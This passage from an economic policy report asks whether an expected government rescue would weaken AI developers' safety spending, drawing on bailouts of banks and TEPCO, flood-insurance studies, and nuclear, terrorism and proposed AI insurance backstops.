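The banks and TEPCO each had both a bailout and a regulatory backlash, although Trout regards the two as alternatives to some extent. On 29 September 2008, after furious calls from voters, the House of Representatives voted down the $700bn bank rescue. American share prices fell by almost 9% that day, and the House passed a revised version on 3 October. In 2010 Congress passed much stricter banking rules, and several of the largest banks later paid billions of dollars each in penalties over the mortgage investments they had sold.

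Japan's last working reactor shut down on 5 May 2012, and just four days later Edano, by then the minister in charge, approved ¥1tn in public funds for TEPCO. Japan also created a new nuclear regulator that year, and TEPCO did not restart a reactor for more than a decade. Edano expected the company to stay under state control for a "considerably long period of time", according to Japan Today's *TEPCO gets Y1 tril in public funds, putting it under gov't control*.

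In these cases, companies that were both at fault and hard to replace were rescued but also faced a backlash. GPU and BP faced a backlash and got little help. The airlines and JLR got help and little punishment, though Congress took passenger screening away from the airlines.

Japan could combine the two because TEPCO's dangerous business was separate from the service people needed. TEPCO also owned gas, oil and coal power stations, so it could keep supplying Tokyo with electricity while its reactors were shut down. An AI developer might have no such alternative. If hospitals used the model that caused the catastrophe, the government could not both ban and preserve it, unless an older model could do the work. Trout may therefore be closer to the truth about AI than these cases suggest.

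Much of the Japanese backlash fell on companies that had not had an accident. Other electricity companies also lost the use of their reactors, and they had to pay into the scheme that kept TEPCO in business.

### What owners and lenders kept

In all of the rescues the owners kept something, at least at first, but the amounts varied widely. JLR's owner lost nothing to the government, while the old shareholders of AIG and TEPCO kept only a small part of what they had owned. The useful comparison for charity hazard is between what owners kept and what they would have had if the government had refused to help. TEPCO's shareholders would probably have got nothing in a bankruptcy, so the rescue saved them less than a tenth of their investment.

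In the earlier model, a developer had $200bn of assets, $150bn from owners and $50bn from lenders. Suppose everyone was certain of a rescue like TEPCO's, in which the owners kept a tenth of their money and the lenders lost nothing. The owners' tenth alone would reduce the amount at stake to $185bn, so the developer would spend $3.1bn a year on care instead of $3.2bn. The yearly risk of a catastrophe would hardly change.

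Protecting the lenders as well would reduce the amount at stake to $135bn. Spending on care would fall to $2.4bn, and the risk would rise from 1% to about 1.5%. Protecting the lenders would cause most of the reduction in care, even though they had provided only a quarter of the money. The imbalance was even greater at TEPCO, which owed its lenders far more than its shares had been worth before the accident.

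Lenders lost money when Lehman failed and when airlines later went bankrupt, but they lost nothing in the AIG and TEPCO rescues. Governments had practical reasons to protect them, since AIG's creditors included banks that were close to failing and TEPCO needed its lenders to keep lending. Voters were also much angrier about managers' pay than about repaying bondholders. In March 2009, AIG's $165m in bonuses caused a national outcry, although its trading partners had received hundreds of times as much.

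## Whether an expected rescue changes how much risk people and firms take

Governments have rescued several companies after disasters, but charity hazard exists only if people expect such help and behave differently because of it. Researchers have tested this mainly on households exposed to floods and, in a separate literature, on banks. Most of the flood studies measure whether people buy insurance, and only a few measure whether they take precautions, which matters more for AI.

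### Flood insurance

In Browne and Hoyt's data on the 50 US states over ten years, more disaster aid went together with more flood insurance. But frequent flooding could explain both, since it gives people more reason to insure and brings their state more aid. Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2013), in *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?*, also pointed out that Browne and Hoyt had counted aid for every kind of disaster, including aid to businesses and local governments. Comparing aid with insurance can also make charity hazard look stronger than it is. A well-insured area needs less aid, so low aid and high insurance can go together even if nobody is relying on the government.

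Kousky and her colleagues got around these problems by using the tendency of American governments to give more disaster aid in election years and in places that could decide the election. A county's electoral importance shouldn't otherwise affect how much flood insurance its residents buy. If they buy less after receiving aid that was larger for political reasons, the aid probably caused the drop. Economists call this an instrumental-variable method.

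Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, studied household flood insurance across the United States from 2000 to 2011. Federal grants reduced the average cover that people bought the following year by $4,000 to $5,000, or about 3%. The average grant was $2,984, so people gave up more cover than they received in aid. Low-interest government loans had no systematic effect.

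The number of people with insurance didn't fall, possibly because the law requires people who receive disaster aid to buy a policy. The grants were also small, and larger ones might have had a different effect. In the 2013 version, which looked only at Florida, insurance coverage fell in the areas with the largest average grants and rose in those with the smallest. People who receive very little may learn that they can't rely on the government.

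A much larger estimate comes from a 2010 survey of homeowners near the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers who first analysed it found that people who expected federal aid were more likely to have flood insurance. Landry, Turner and Petrolia (2021), in *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance*, reanalysed the answers of 548 households, leaving out those that might have been required to insure because they had already received aid. They predicted how much aid people would expect from past payments in each county and its politicians' seats on the congressional subcommittees that oversee disaster spending. They found instead that people who were optimistic about aid were 25% to 42% less likely to have flood insurance.

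The same survey therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on the method. The later method is better in principle, but it is valid only if past aid and committee seats affect insurance solely through people's expectations. Past aid could break this assumption, because it might also remind people that their county floods. The estimate is also imprecise. An earlier draft put the reduction at about 33 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 to 57.

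*Natural Disasters and Governmental Aid* used 6,100 responses from homeowners in Germany surveyed in 2012 and 2014. About 29% said they would expect financial help from public institutions or charities after a flood. In flood-prone areas, these people were about 9 percentage points less likely to say they had flood insurance. Elsewhere there was no reliable difference, which makes sense because people who face little flood risk have little reason to think about insurance or aid. But only 7.5% of the respondents lived in flood-prone areas, and many people seem to have been wrong about their own policies, since almost 70% said they had flood insurance while insurers' figures suggest about 35% did.

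How certain the help is may matter as much as how generous it is. Austria has a permanent disaster fund that normally pays 20% to 30% of a household's losses. Germany has no such fund, but its politicians sometimes pay much more, especially near elections. Raschky, Schwarze and colleagues (2010), in *Uncertainty of Governmental Relief and the Crowding out of Insurance*, asked people in parts of both countries that flooded in 2005 how much they would pay for full insurance. People who considered flood relief the government's job offered less, and the difference was greater in Austria. One of the two statistical methods implies that this view cut offers by roughly half in Germany and about 90% in Austria.

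Those percentages are uncertain because only 65 of the 223 respondents were Austrian and only 49 people across both countries held the view in question. Also, someone who thinks the government *should* pay may not expect it to.

In *An experimental study of charity hazard*, Robinson, Botzen and Zhou (2021) directly controlled how certain government aid was. They gave 200 students in Amsterdam an imaginary bank balance, and the students made a series of decisions about flood insurance at different prices and levels of risk. About a quarter of the students received real money based on one of their decisions. Some students read that the government would not compensate anyone. Others read that it would certainly pay half of an uninsured loss, or that there was a 50% chance it would pay all of it. In another version, students read that one political commentator was sure the government would pay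 everything and another was sure it would pay nothing.

The students bought less insurance when the aid was certain or when they knew the odds, but not when the commentators disagreed. An AI company's prospect of a rescue looks most like that last case, because no government has promised one and informed people disagree about whether it would come.

Other experiments have found no effect. Osberghaus and Reif (2021) tested different relief schemes on students in Mannheim, Germany, and on residents of flood-prone parts of Dornbirn, Austria. The design of the scheme did not affect insurance decisions in either group.

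*Charity hazard in climate adaptation* (Roeckert, Mogge and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in western Mongolia in which some households received cash during the extreme winter of 2020–21. The money had almost no effect on whether they bought livestock insurance, and the results rule out a fall in uptake of more than about 2 percentage points. Randomisation makes this the cleanest design of all, but one payment may not have persuaded herders that more would follow.

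Studies of US data have produced conflicting results. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found that counties had 5.2% more flood insurance policies in the year after a federal payout. The requirement to buy insurance after receiving aid could explain some of that increase, as could fresh memories of the flood. Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) found that federal grants for clearing debris and rebuilding public infrastructure reduced the share of people with flood insurance. These grants don't pay for home repairs, so they may reduce coverage by leading people to expect government help more generally.

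Expected aid probably leads some people to buy less insurance, especially when they face a real risk and can predict that help will come. Most of the studies that best separate cause from effect find a reduction, but estimates range from no effect to a drop of a third or more.

### Precautions against floods

The evidence on precautions is more limited and more mixed. In the German survey, people who expected help were 4.7 percentage points *more* likely to have taken at least one of six protective measures, such as fitting flaps that stop sewage flowing back into the house.

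The researchers suggest that this is because German governments often help only the uninsured, so a household can lose its chance of aid by buying insurance but not by fitting a flap. That explains why people might prefer flaps to insurance, but not why those who expect aid would fit more of them, since aid would still pay for part of the damage a flap prevents. Cautious people may be more likely to protect their homes and to find out who would help them. The researchers treat the result as a correlation.

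In some Dutch and American studies, people who looked to the government for protection or aid were less inclined to protect their homes from floods. In a survey of 494 homeowners in the Dutch river delta, people who thought the government was responsible for dealing with flood risk were less willing to buy sandbags. In flood-prone parts of New York City, homeowners who expected federal aid were less likely to have raised their houses, according to Landry and colleagues' review of earlier work. But a study of 829 homeowners on the Gulf coast found that expecting aid had no effect on their precautions against wind damage.

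When people buy less insurance, that is poor evidence that they are taking less care. Insurance and disaster aid both replace money, but precautions also protect things that aid can't replace, such as family photographs and the lives of the people in the house. An AI company's managers similarly have reasons beyond the company's finances to prevent a catastrophe. They could go to prison or lose their reputations, and most presumably don't want to cause deaths.

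### Banks and terrorism insurers

Banks resemble AI developers more than households do. Both kinds of firm employ people to study what governments will do, and the harm from their failures falls largely on others. Research on banks also measures the risks they take, not just the insurance they buy.

In *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (2012), Lammertjan Dam and Michael Koetter studied German banks from 1995 to 2006. Weak banks are more likely both to take risks and to need rescuing, so a simple comparison would not show whether expecting a rescue makes banks take more risk. Dam and Koetter used differences in regional politics, which affected whether a troubled bank got help but, they argued, did not directly affect how risky it was. A large increase in the expected chance of a rescue (two standard deviations) raised a bank's probability of getting into serious trouble from 6.6% to 9.4%.

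Reint Gropp, Christian Gruendl and Andre Guettler studied what happened when banks lost a guarantee in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (2014). German savings banks had long had explicit public guarantees, which private banks considered unfair. After a legal dispute, Germany agreed in 2001 to remove them. The savings banks then stopped lending to their riskiest customers and charged the remaining ones more. An early version of the paper estimated that the average loan shrank by about 17%. German banks that had never had the guarantee did not change in the same way, so wider economic conditions are unlikely to explain the result.

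A guarantee can also make a bank more cautious, because it makes the bank more valuable to its owners, who then have more to lose if it closes. Gropp, Hendrik Hakenes and Isabel Schnabel, in *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* (2011), compared banks in many rich countries and found no sign that guarantees made the protected banks riskier, except for publicly owned ones. The protected banks' competitors did take more risk, probably because the protected banks could borrow cheaply and reduced their competitors' profits. If AI followed this pattern, the danger from an expected rescue might come mainly from smaller developers taking more risk to compete with one that expects to be rescued.

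Extra risk can also be hard to see. In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (2014), Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found that American banks that received public money in the 2008 crisis moved towards riskier loans and investments. The banks did this within each category that regulators tracked, so official safety measures did not reveal the change. An AI developer could likewise run every test a regulator asked for and spend less looking for dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

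Lenders gave America's largest banks a discount on borrowing, which suggests that they expected rescues before and during the 2008 financial crisis, but such expectations can change. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025), Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu estimated that investors considered a bailout of these banks much less likely after Lehman's failure and the reforms that followed. After adjusting for each bank's risk of insolvency, they found that the banks had to pay considerably more to borrow than before.

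Terrorism insurance also provides some evidence. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government agreed to bear part of insurers' losses from future attacks without charging them in advance. Trout cites a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky as evidence that this arrangement made insurers less careful than similar programmes did in other rich countries. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky found that American insurers spread their terrorism cover less widely than their ordinary property cover, which would leave them more exposed to a single attack. This may be because the government would pay for much of a very large loss, but the market for terrorism cover is also smaller, with fewer customers to spread the risk across.

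These insurers and the German savings banks had explicit promises. The banks Dam and Koetter studied had none, but they had seen others receive help. AI developers have neither a promise nor any example of a government rescuing a developer after a catastrophe.

### What carries over to AI developers

The few large companies that build the most capable AI models have good access to ministers. Unlike a household on a flood plain, they can work out how a government might respond to a disaster. They can also lobby for a favourable response, so the chance of a rescue depends partly on their own efforts. Sam Altman has said that he expects the government to become the industry's insurer of last resort.

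Developers also need enormous amounts of money to build data centres, and they increasingly borrow it. The more a developer borrows, the more its behaviour depends on whether its lenders demand caution. Governments have usually protected lenders in rescues, so the evidence from banks becomes more relevant as the industry's debts grow.

But people who stand to gain from a rescue may never think about it. A 1978 study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, cited by Raschky and colleagues, found that most American homeowners in areas prone to natural disasters did not expect federal aid, yet often went uninsured. An outsider who saw the aid and the lack of insurance could easily have concluded that people went uninsured because of the aid.

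The founder of an AI company might be in the same position. A founder who believes that the company's models are safe, or that a catastrophe would end civilisation, has no reason to plan for a government loan afterwards. AI developers also have no experience of a catastrophe that would trigger a rescue, whereas a bank manager makes thousands of loans and sees many fail.

An expected rescue could affect a company even if its founder never thinks about it. Lenders who expect the government to repay them may not insist on an outside safety review, so the company would face less scrutiny.

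AI developers also take a different kind of risk from banks. A bank earns more by lending to riskier customers, so a guarantee rewards it directly for taking risk. A developer gains from carelessness mainly by saving time and money. That gain could be very large in a race to release the best model, but none of the bank studies measures anything like it.

### Charity hazard among the other distortions

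Even if charity hazard exists in AI, developers may have stronger reasons to take too little care. Trout lists seven distortions that can affect a firm's care before it buys insurance. Applied to AI, they work roughly as follows:

| Distortion | How it could reduce an AI developer's care |
|---|---|
| Judgment-proofness | The developer can't lose more than it owns, however much harm it does |
| Competition | Time spent on safety lets rivals get ahead, and they can copy the results of safety research for free |
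| Information asymmetries | Customers can't easily tell which product is safer, so they may not pay more for it |
| Collective action problems | Every developer suffers if one ruins the industry's reputation, but each would rather let the others pay to protect it |
| Financial distress | A company about to run out of money puts immediate survival first |
| Charity hazard | Public help would spare the developer some of the cost of a catastrophe |
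| Behavioural biases | Founders underestimate rare dangers or overestimate their ability to control them |

Trout does not rank the seven and does not seem to regard charity hazard as the main problem. But Trout says that charity hazard in the industry is "growing" because governments increasingly treat AI as critical. This treatment is evidence that a rescue is becoming more likely, but not that developers are responding to that prospect.

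Trout focuses more on psychology, arguing that start-up investors favour founders who take big risks because they expect most of their companies to fail and a few to succeed spectacularly. There is also a version of what economists call the winner's curse. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the object's value. Similarly, the company that builds the most powerful AI agents first may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Companies would soon correct such mistakes if accidents were frequent, but catastrophes may be too rare for them to learn in time.

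Charity hazard still matters even though the other distortions are larger, because they can make it worse. In the earlier model, a developer with $200bn at stake accepted a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and the prospect of a rescue raised this to about 1.7%. Suppose the developer believes the danger is half its true size. Without a rescue, it spends $1.8bn a year on care, and the true risk is 2%. If it also expects the rescue, it spends only $0.8bn, and the risk is 3.3%. The rescue now adds about 1.3 percentage points to the risk, twice as much as before, because the developer has already skipped precautions that reduced risk a lot for their cost.

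More extreme overconfidence has the opposite effect. If the developer thinks the danger is less than a fifth of its true size, it spends nothing on care whether or not it expects a rescue, so charity hazard does not add to the yearly risk, which is 5% in both cases.

Competition has the same effect in this model. If each dollar a developer spends on care also costs it a dollar in business lost to rivals, the figures are the same as for the developer that sees half the danger. If each dollar spent costs it four or more in lost business, the developer spends nothing on care. Charity hazard therefore does the most damage when the other distortions are serious but leave developers some reason to be careful. Leading developers spend money on safety and sometimes delay a release, so they are probably not at the extreme where expecting a rescue would make no difference.

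If a government ruled out rescues, most of the problem would remain. In the example with the overconfident developer, the yearly risk would fall only from 3.3% to 2%. It would fall to 0.2% if the developer saw the danger correctly and had to bear the full $1,000bn of harm.

### Where an expected rescue would show up

Few developers would admit to taking less care because they expected a bailout, so researchers could look for indirect signs in developers' stock-market filings, credit ratings and debt prices.

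A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States has to describe the main risks to its business. The filings that AI developers made in 2026 help show which accidents they fear and which losses their insurance would not cover, but they are a poor guide to whether the companies expect a rescue. The lawyers who write these filings try to warn investors of everything that could go wrong, so they have little reason to mention possible public help, which is good news for investors. Mentioning it would also be politically embarrassing.

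Even a flat denial that the government would rescue an industry would be weak evidence that it wouldn't. For decades, the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told investors that the government did not guarantee their debts. Investors lent to them at low interest rates anyway, and were right to, because the government protected the companies' lenders when it took control of both in September 2008.

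Credit ratings can be better evidence of whether a rescue is expected. The main rating agencies usually judge how likely a bank would be to repay its debts on its own, then raise the rating if they expect the government to help. They treat many state-owned companies similarly. The size of the increase shows how much support the agency expects. If an agency raised a privately owned AI developer's rating for this reason, that would be good evidence that informed outsiders expected a rescue. But the agency might have a financial crisis in mind rather than a catastrophe, so its explanation would matter as much as the rating.

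The prices of bonds and credit default swaps reflect investors' own expectations. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower fails to repay. The buyer pays a yearly fee, which is higher when default looks more likely. If investors expect a rescue, the fee should be lower than the company's finances alone would justify. Researchers used roughly this reasoning to measure the discount for large banks.

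An expected rescue of an AI developer would be hard to detect from the interest its lenders charge. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost lenders everything they had lent. If they expected no rescue, they would want about one extra percentage point of interest. If they thought there was an 80% chance that the government would repay them, and the developer's reduced care raised the risk to 1.25%, they would want only a quarter of a point. Changes in how investors judge the company's revenue and debts could easily hide that three-quarter-point difference. It would be even harder to find if lenders had never considered a catastrophe, because they would then charge nothing for the risk whether or not they expected a rescue.

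The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose sharply in November 2025, as investors worried that the company had borrowed too much and might not earn enough to repay its debts. The rise is weak evidence that investors did not expect the government to rescue AI companies. CoreWeave rents out computing capacity and does not develop frontier models, so little can be inferred from the price about what investors would expect if an AI model caused a disaster, or whether they would expect a rescue of a company whose models hospitals and the armed forces used. Even for CoreWeave, a high price doesn't rule out some hope of a rescue, since the price might have been higher without that hope.

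Researchers would learn more from price movements after an accident than from price levels on an ordinary day. If a serious accident made a developer's share price collapse while its bond prices hardly moved, lenders might be expecting the government to protect them. They might instead think the company could afford the damages, so researchers would need to compare the likely damages with the company's assets.

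None of these prices would show how much care a developer took. To measure that, researchers would need a sudden change in the prospect of a rescue that affected some developers and not others, similar to the change for the German savings banks. They could then compare the developers' safety spending, testing times and delayed releases. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, one company's change of strategy could distort the result. Internal documents that emerge in lawsuits might be more informative, especially if they showed managers or lenders discussing who would pay for a catastrophe when they decided how much to spend on preventing one.

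## Proposals to make the government's backstop explicit and charge for it

If the public will end up paying for an AI catastrophe anyway, the government could say so, set conditions and charge developers in advance for the help they expect. This would not make a refusal to rescue them any more believable.

Such a charge affects safety only if it decreases when a developer becomes safer. In the earlier model, a developer that expected a rescue stood to lose $120bn in a catastrophe that would do $1,000bn of harm. It spent $2.2bn a year on care, and the yearly risk was about 1.7%. Suppose the government charged it an annual fee equal to the yearly risk multiplied by the other $880bn. Each reduction in risk would then save the developer as much as if it bore the whole loss. It would spend $6.4bn a year on care, the risk would fall to 0.2%, and the fee would be about $1.8bn. A flat fee of $1.8bn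 a year would raise the same money but leave spending on care at $2.2bn, because the developer could not reduce the fee by taking more care.

### How much private insurers will cover

Many business insurance policies do not mention AI, so they may cover some of the harm it does. Insurers are now preparing to remove that cover. By April 2026 American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Others, such as AIG, have obtained permission to add exclusions but say they have no current plans to do so.

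OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300m for new AI risks, less than the $1.5bn that Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Policies designed for AI usually have limits of $25m to $50m. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times.

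Insurers worry less about one large claim than about thousands at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m from a single company, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral. But if a model that thousands of businesses used had a serious flaw, those businesses might all claim together. Insurers normally use many customers' premiums to pay the few who suffer losses, which doesn't work if most customers suffer losses at the same time.

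Trout's upper bound of $20bn for commercial insurance comes from the largest existing policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators. Each covers a few billion dollars, and some companies hold several. Insurers are not offering AI developers nearly that much. After talking to insurers, Trout expected a few of them to cover catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the amount covered. They would probably not offer cover much above $500m. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover many of the disasters that could lead to a rescue.

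### Nuclear accidents: three layers

The United States faced a similar gap in the 1950s, when electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without insurance and insurers would not offer enough. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the $60m of cover that insurers were willing to sell. The government promised up to $500m more and capped the operators' liability at the combined $560m.

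Today the operator's insurer pays roughly the first $500m of damage to the public, in return for a yearly premium. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the country's reactors share the cost after the accident, whoever caused it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts this second layer at about $13bn, but an inflation adjustment in 2023 raised the maximum contribution to about $158m per reactor, or roughly $15bn for some 95 reactors.

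An accident that did $10bn of damage would therefore cost the insurer $500m and the owners $100m for each reactor. The owners would pay their share over four years, in yearly instalments of up to about $25m per reactor.

The law ends the operators' liability at the top of the second layer and provides that Congress will then decide how to compensate the remaining victims. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer, which is more definite than the law. Nobody pays a premium for this layer, so even the standard example of an explicit backstop has an implicit guarantee at the top.

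Premiums for the first layer track risk fairly well. The insurers' engineers inspect each plant and add a surcharge if they find problems, and Trout reports that these surcharges match the regulator's safety findings. A 1981 study estimated from the premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the government's estimate at the time was once in 20,000. A 1992 review of the accident record found the insurers' figure more accurate.

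Careful and careless owners pay the same for the second layer. But because each owner may have to pay for the others' accidents, they have a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, they set up a joint inspection body. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that when one company ignored the body's warnings, the body shared them with the company's board and the regulator, and this led to the chief executive's dismissal.

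The government's own pricing was much cruder. It charged a fixed rate based on a plant's maximum power output, so operators could not reduce the fee by running the plant more safely. The government made a modest profit overall, but only because no accident was large enough to reach its layer of coverage.

Insurers' cover for nuclear accidents has risen from $60m in 1957 to $500m today, but it has fallen after inflation, since the original $60m would now be worth about $700m. Insurers do keep more of the risk themselves now instead of passing it on to other insurers. Most of the growth in total private cover came from the owners' shared layer, which did not exist in 1957 and which allowed the government to phase out its original promise.

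### Terrorism: nothing to pay beforehand

Insurers paid $32.5bn after the attacks of September 2001 and then began to exclude terrorism from their policies. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. In 2002 Congress required insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and agreed to share large losses with them.

The government pays only if the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism and the industry's losses pass $200m. Each insurer first pays claims up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance covered. The government pays 80% of claims above that, until total losses reach $100bn. Suppose an insurer collected $1bn in those premiums last year and faces $1.2bn of claims. It pays the first $200m and a fifth of the remaining $1bn, or $400m in all, and the government pays $800m.

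The government charges insurers nothing for this in advance. It can recover money later through a surcharge on business insurance, but companies would pay the same rate no matter how well they guarded their buildings. Trout and colleagues call the programme "a straight subsidy", and there is some evidence that it made insurers less careful.

Private cover came back, and Congress has gradually made insurers bear more of the loss. In 2003 the government paid 90% of losses above a deductible much smaller than today's. But the market still depends on the programme. BOMA International (2026), a lobby group for building owners that wants Congress to extend the programme, says some property owners were in technical default on their loans when it lapsed for two weeks around the start of 2015.

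Congress originally created the programme to last three years. It now expires at the end of 2027, and in June 2026 the House voted 373–15 to extend it to 2034 (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026). The Senate passed its own version on 28 September without a recorded vote (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The chambers still had to reconcile the different thresholds in the two versions (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026). No attack has led to a claim on the programme, so its rules for sharing losses remain untested.

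### Floods: the government as insurer

Under the National Flood Insurance Program, the government itself bears the risk. Homeowners pay a yearly premium, and after a flood the government covers up to $250,000 of damage to the house and $100,000 to its contents. Private companies sell most of the policies and handle the claims for a fee. The government offers policies only where the local authority enforces building rules for flood-prone land.

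For decades, the programme deliberately undercharged many older houses. Since 2021 it has estimated the risk to each property separately, but the law limits most yearly increases to 18%. A homeowner who pays $1,000 for a policy that should cost $3,000 will therefore take seven years to reach the full price. The programme has repeatedly had to borrow from the Treasury. Congress cancelled $16bn of its debt in 2017, and by 2025 the programme owed about $22.5bn.

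Few private insurers tried to compete with these prices. Higher federal premiums and a 2019 rule requiring lenders to accept suitable private policies have helped a small private market grow in recent years. If the government undercharged for covering AI catastrophes, it could likewise drive out insurers who might otherwise inspect AI developers.

### A fee for each training run

Trout's first proposal, in the 2024 paper on uninsurable risks, was a government scheme that every developer training a model above a certain size would have to join. The developer would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover its liability for disasters too large to insure. The fee would depend on the computation used in training, adjusted for software efficiency, and on how likely experts thought a disaster was. If they estimated a 1% chance of a disaster costing $100bn, for example, the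 fee for that risk might be $1bn.

The government could not check these estimates against experience, because such disasters are rare or have never happened. Trout would therefore pay the experts according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted.

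Suppose the government asks 100 experts whether a planned model is dangerous. Each has seen one piece of evidence, either worrying or reassuring. They all know that 60 of them will have seen worrying evidence if the model is dangerous, but only 20 if it is safe. Before looking at the evidence, they thought the model was as likely to be dangerous as safe.

An expert who saw worrying evidence now thinks there is a 75% chance that the model is dangerous, and so expects 50 of the 100 to answer "yes" (75% of 60 plus 25% of 20). An expert who saw reassuring evidence thinks the chance is one in three and expects about 33. The score for each answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by the average predicted share, using a geometric average. If everyone is honest, the scores are:

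| | Actual "yes" answers | Average prediction | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is dangerous | 60 | about 43 | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| Model is safe | 20 | about 36 | −0.59 | +0.24 |

The worried expert expects an honest "yes" to score 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about +0.11, and a dishonest "no" to score about −0.19. The reassured expert expects about +0.05 for an honest "no" and about −0.28 for a dishonest "yes". Both do better by telling the truth, even though nobody ever finds out whether the model was dangerous. Experts also receive a second score that rewards accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

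The method works only if each expert expects most of the others to be honest, but developers have a strong reason to lie. Reducing the estimated risk from 1% to 0.5% would save a developer $500m on a $1bn fee. Trout suggests surveying far more independent experts than developers, and perhaps ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. A developer could still exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees. Trout expects this temptation to stop developers from agreeing to understate the risk, but it could also make the fees too high.

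It is also unclear how well the fee would reward care. If the survey covered only models of a certain size, careful and careless developers would pay the same. If it covered each developer's safeguards, most independent experts would know little about them. A fee paid at training would give a developer no further reason to be careful when it released the model.

Trout would spend some of the money on safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add the most public money to projects with many supporters. Trout acknowledges that both the survey method and this way of funding research need more testing.

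### Compulsory insurance from a mutual

Trout's 2025 article proposes that the government require a few leading developers to insure against specific catastrophes, for at least about $2bn each. The insurers could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers could not meet the requirement through a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive would have little reason to challenge its parent.

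Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell such a policy, Trout wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it insures. It would return any surplus to them, and they could lend it engineers who understood the technology. If the developers failed to agree on a mutual, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly, which would probably cost more. Either way, a single insurer would cover the whole industry, so it could pay for safety research without rival insurers benefiting for free.

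A $2bn policy would cover 0.2% of the harm from a $1,000bn catastrophe, and the public would still bear most of the rest. The requirement would therefore improve safety mainly by giving an outsider a reason to inspect each developer and the power to raise its premium. At the rates insurers suggested for smaller policies, the premium would be $120m to $200m a year, which a leading developer could easily afford. In the earlier model, a developer spent $2.2bn a year on care, so even a large discount for safety might influence it less than a threat to withdraw the compulsory cover.

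Trout's employer, which sells AI insurance, could benefit from such a requirement.

### Two plans with the state on top

The two proposals published in 2026 borrow the layers of the nuclear scheme. In the CSIS paper, Gregory Allen, a former adviser there, recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for AI catastrophes but hold it in reserve until a national database of AI incidents shows what losses to expect. Private insurers would pay first, then the AI industry, then the government. The law would have to define in advance which failures counted and who would certify them. Allen points to the drug company Merck, which spent years arguing with insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, with about $1.4bn at stake.

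Collecting data before setting a fee makes sense, but the database would mostly contain small accidents. A thousand reports of chatbots inventing refund policies would be little help in estimating the chance that AI agents will shut down a power grid. The government might wait years for data and still not know what to charge.

CSIS also argues that a backstop would cost nothing if it was never needed. The government would then pay out nothing, but if developers took less care because they were counting on the backstop, the public would bear more risk from the day Congress passed the law.

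*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al.) argues that private insurers could cover AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Above that, developers would insure one another through a mutual, and investors might take some of the risk by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a disaster happens. The government would cover the rest. In return, it could demand payment, security measures and more openness from developers. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of AI models, which no private inspector could produce.

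CSIS puts the suggested layers at roughly $500m from private insurers and the low tens of billions from the industry. If the industry's layer were $20bn, a disaster costing $100bn would leave the government paying $79.5bn. The price of the government's layer therefore matters most, but it is the part CSIS describes in least detail.

The people behind these plans could gain from them. Fathom, a non-profit organisation, paid for the CSIS paper, which recommends Fathom's own idea of having governments license independent bodies to check AI systems. A Fathom employee also co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so the two proposals are not fully independent. That report's other authors include employees of insurers and brokers, which could earn premiums and fees from the lower layers, and of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose largest losses the state would cover. The report says that its authors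 don't speak for their employers and don't all endorse every claim. It also names charity hazard as a problem and says that a good scheme would make the industry pay for risks that now fall on taxpayers.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, experts on insurance law, doubt that AI is so hard to insure. In May 2026 they wrote that such concerns "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", according to CSIS. They point out that existing policies already cover some AI claims, and they expect a specialised market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. Several insurers have begun to sell AI cover without government help.

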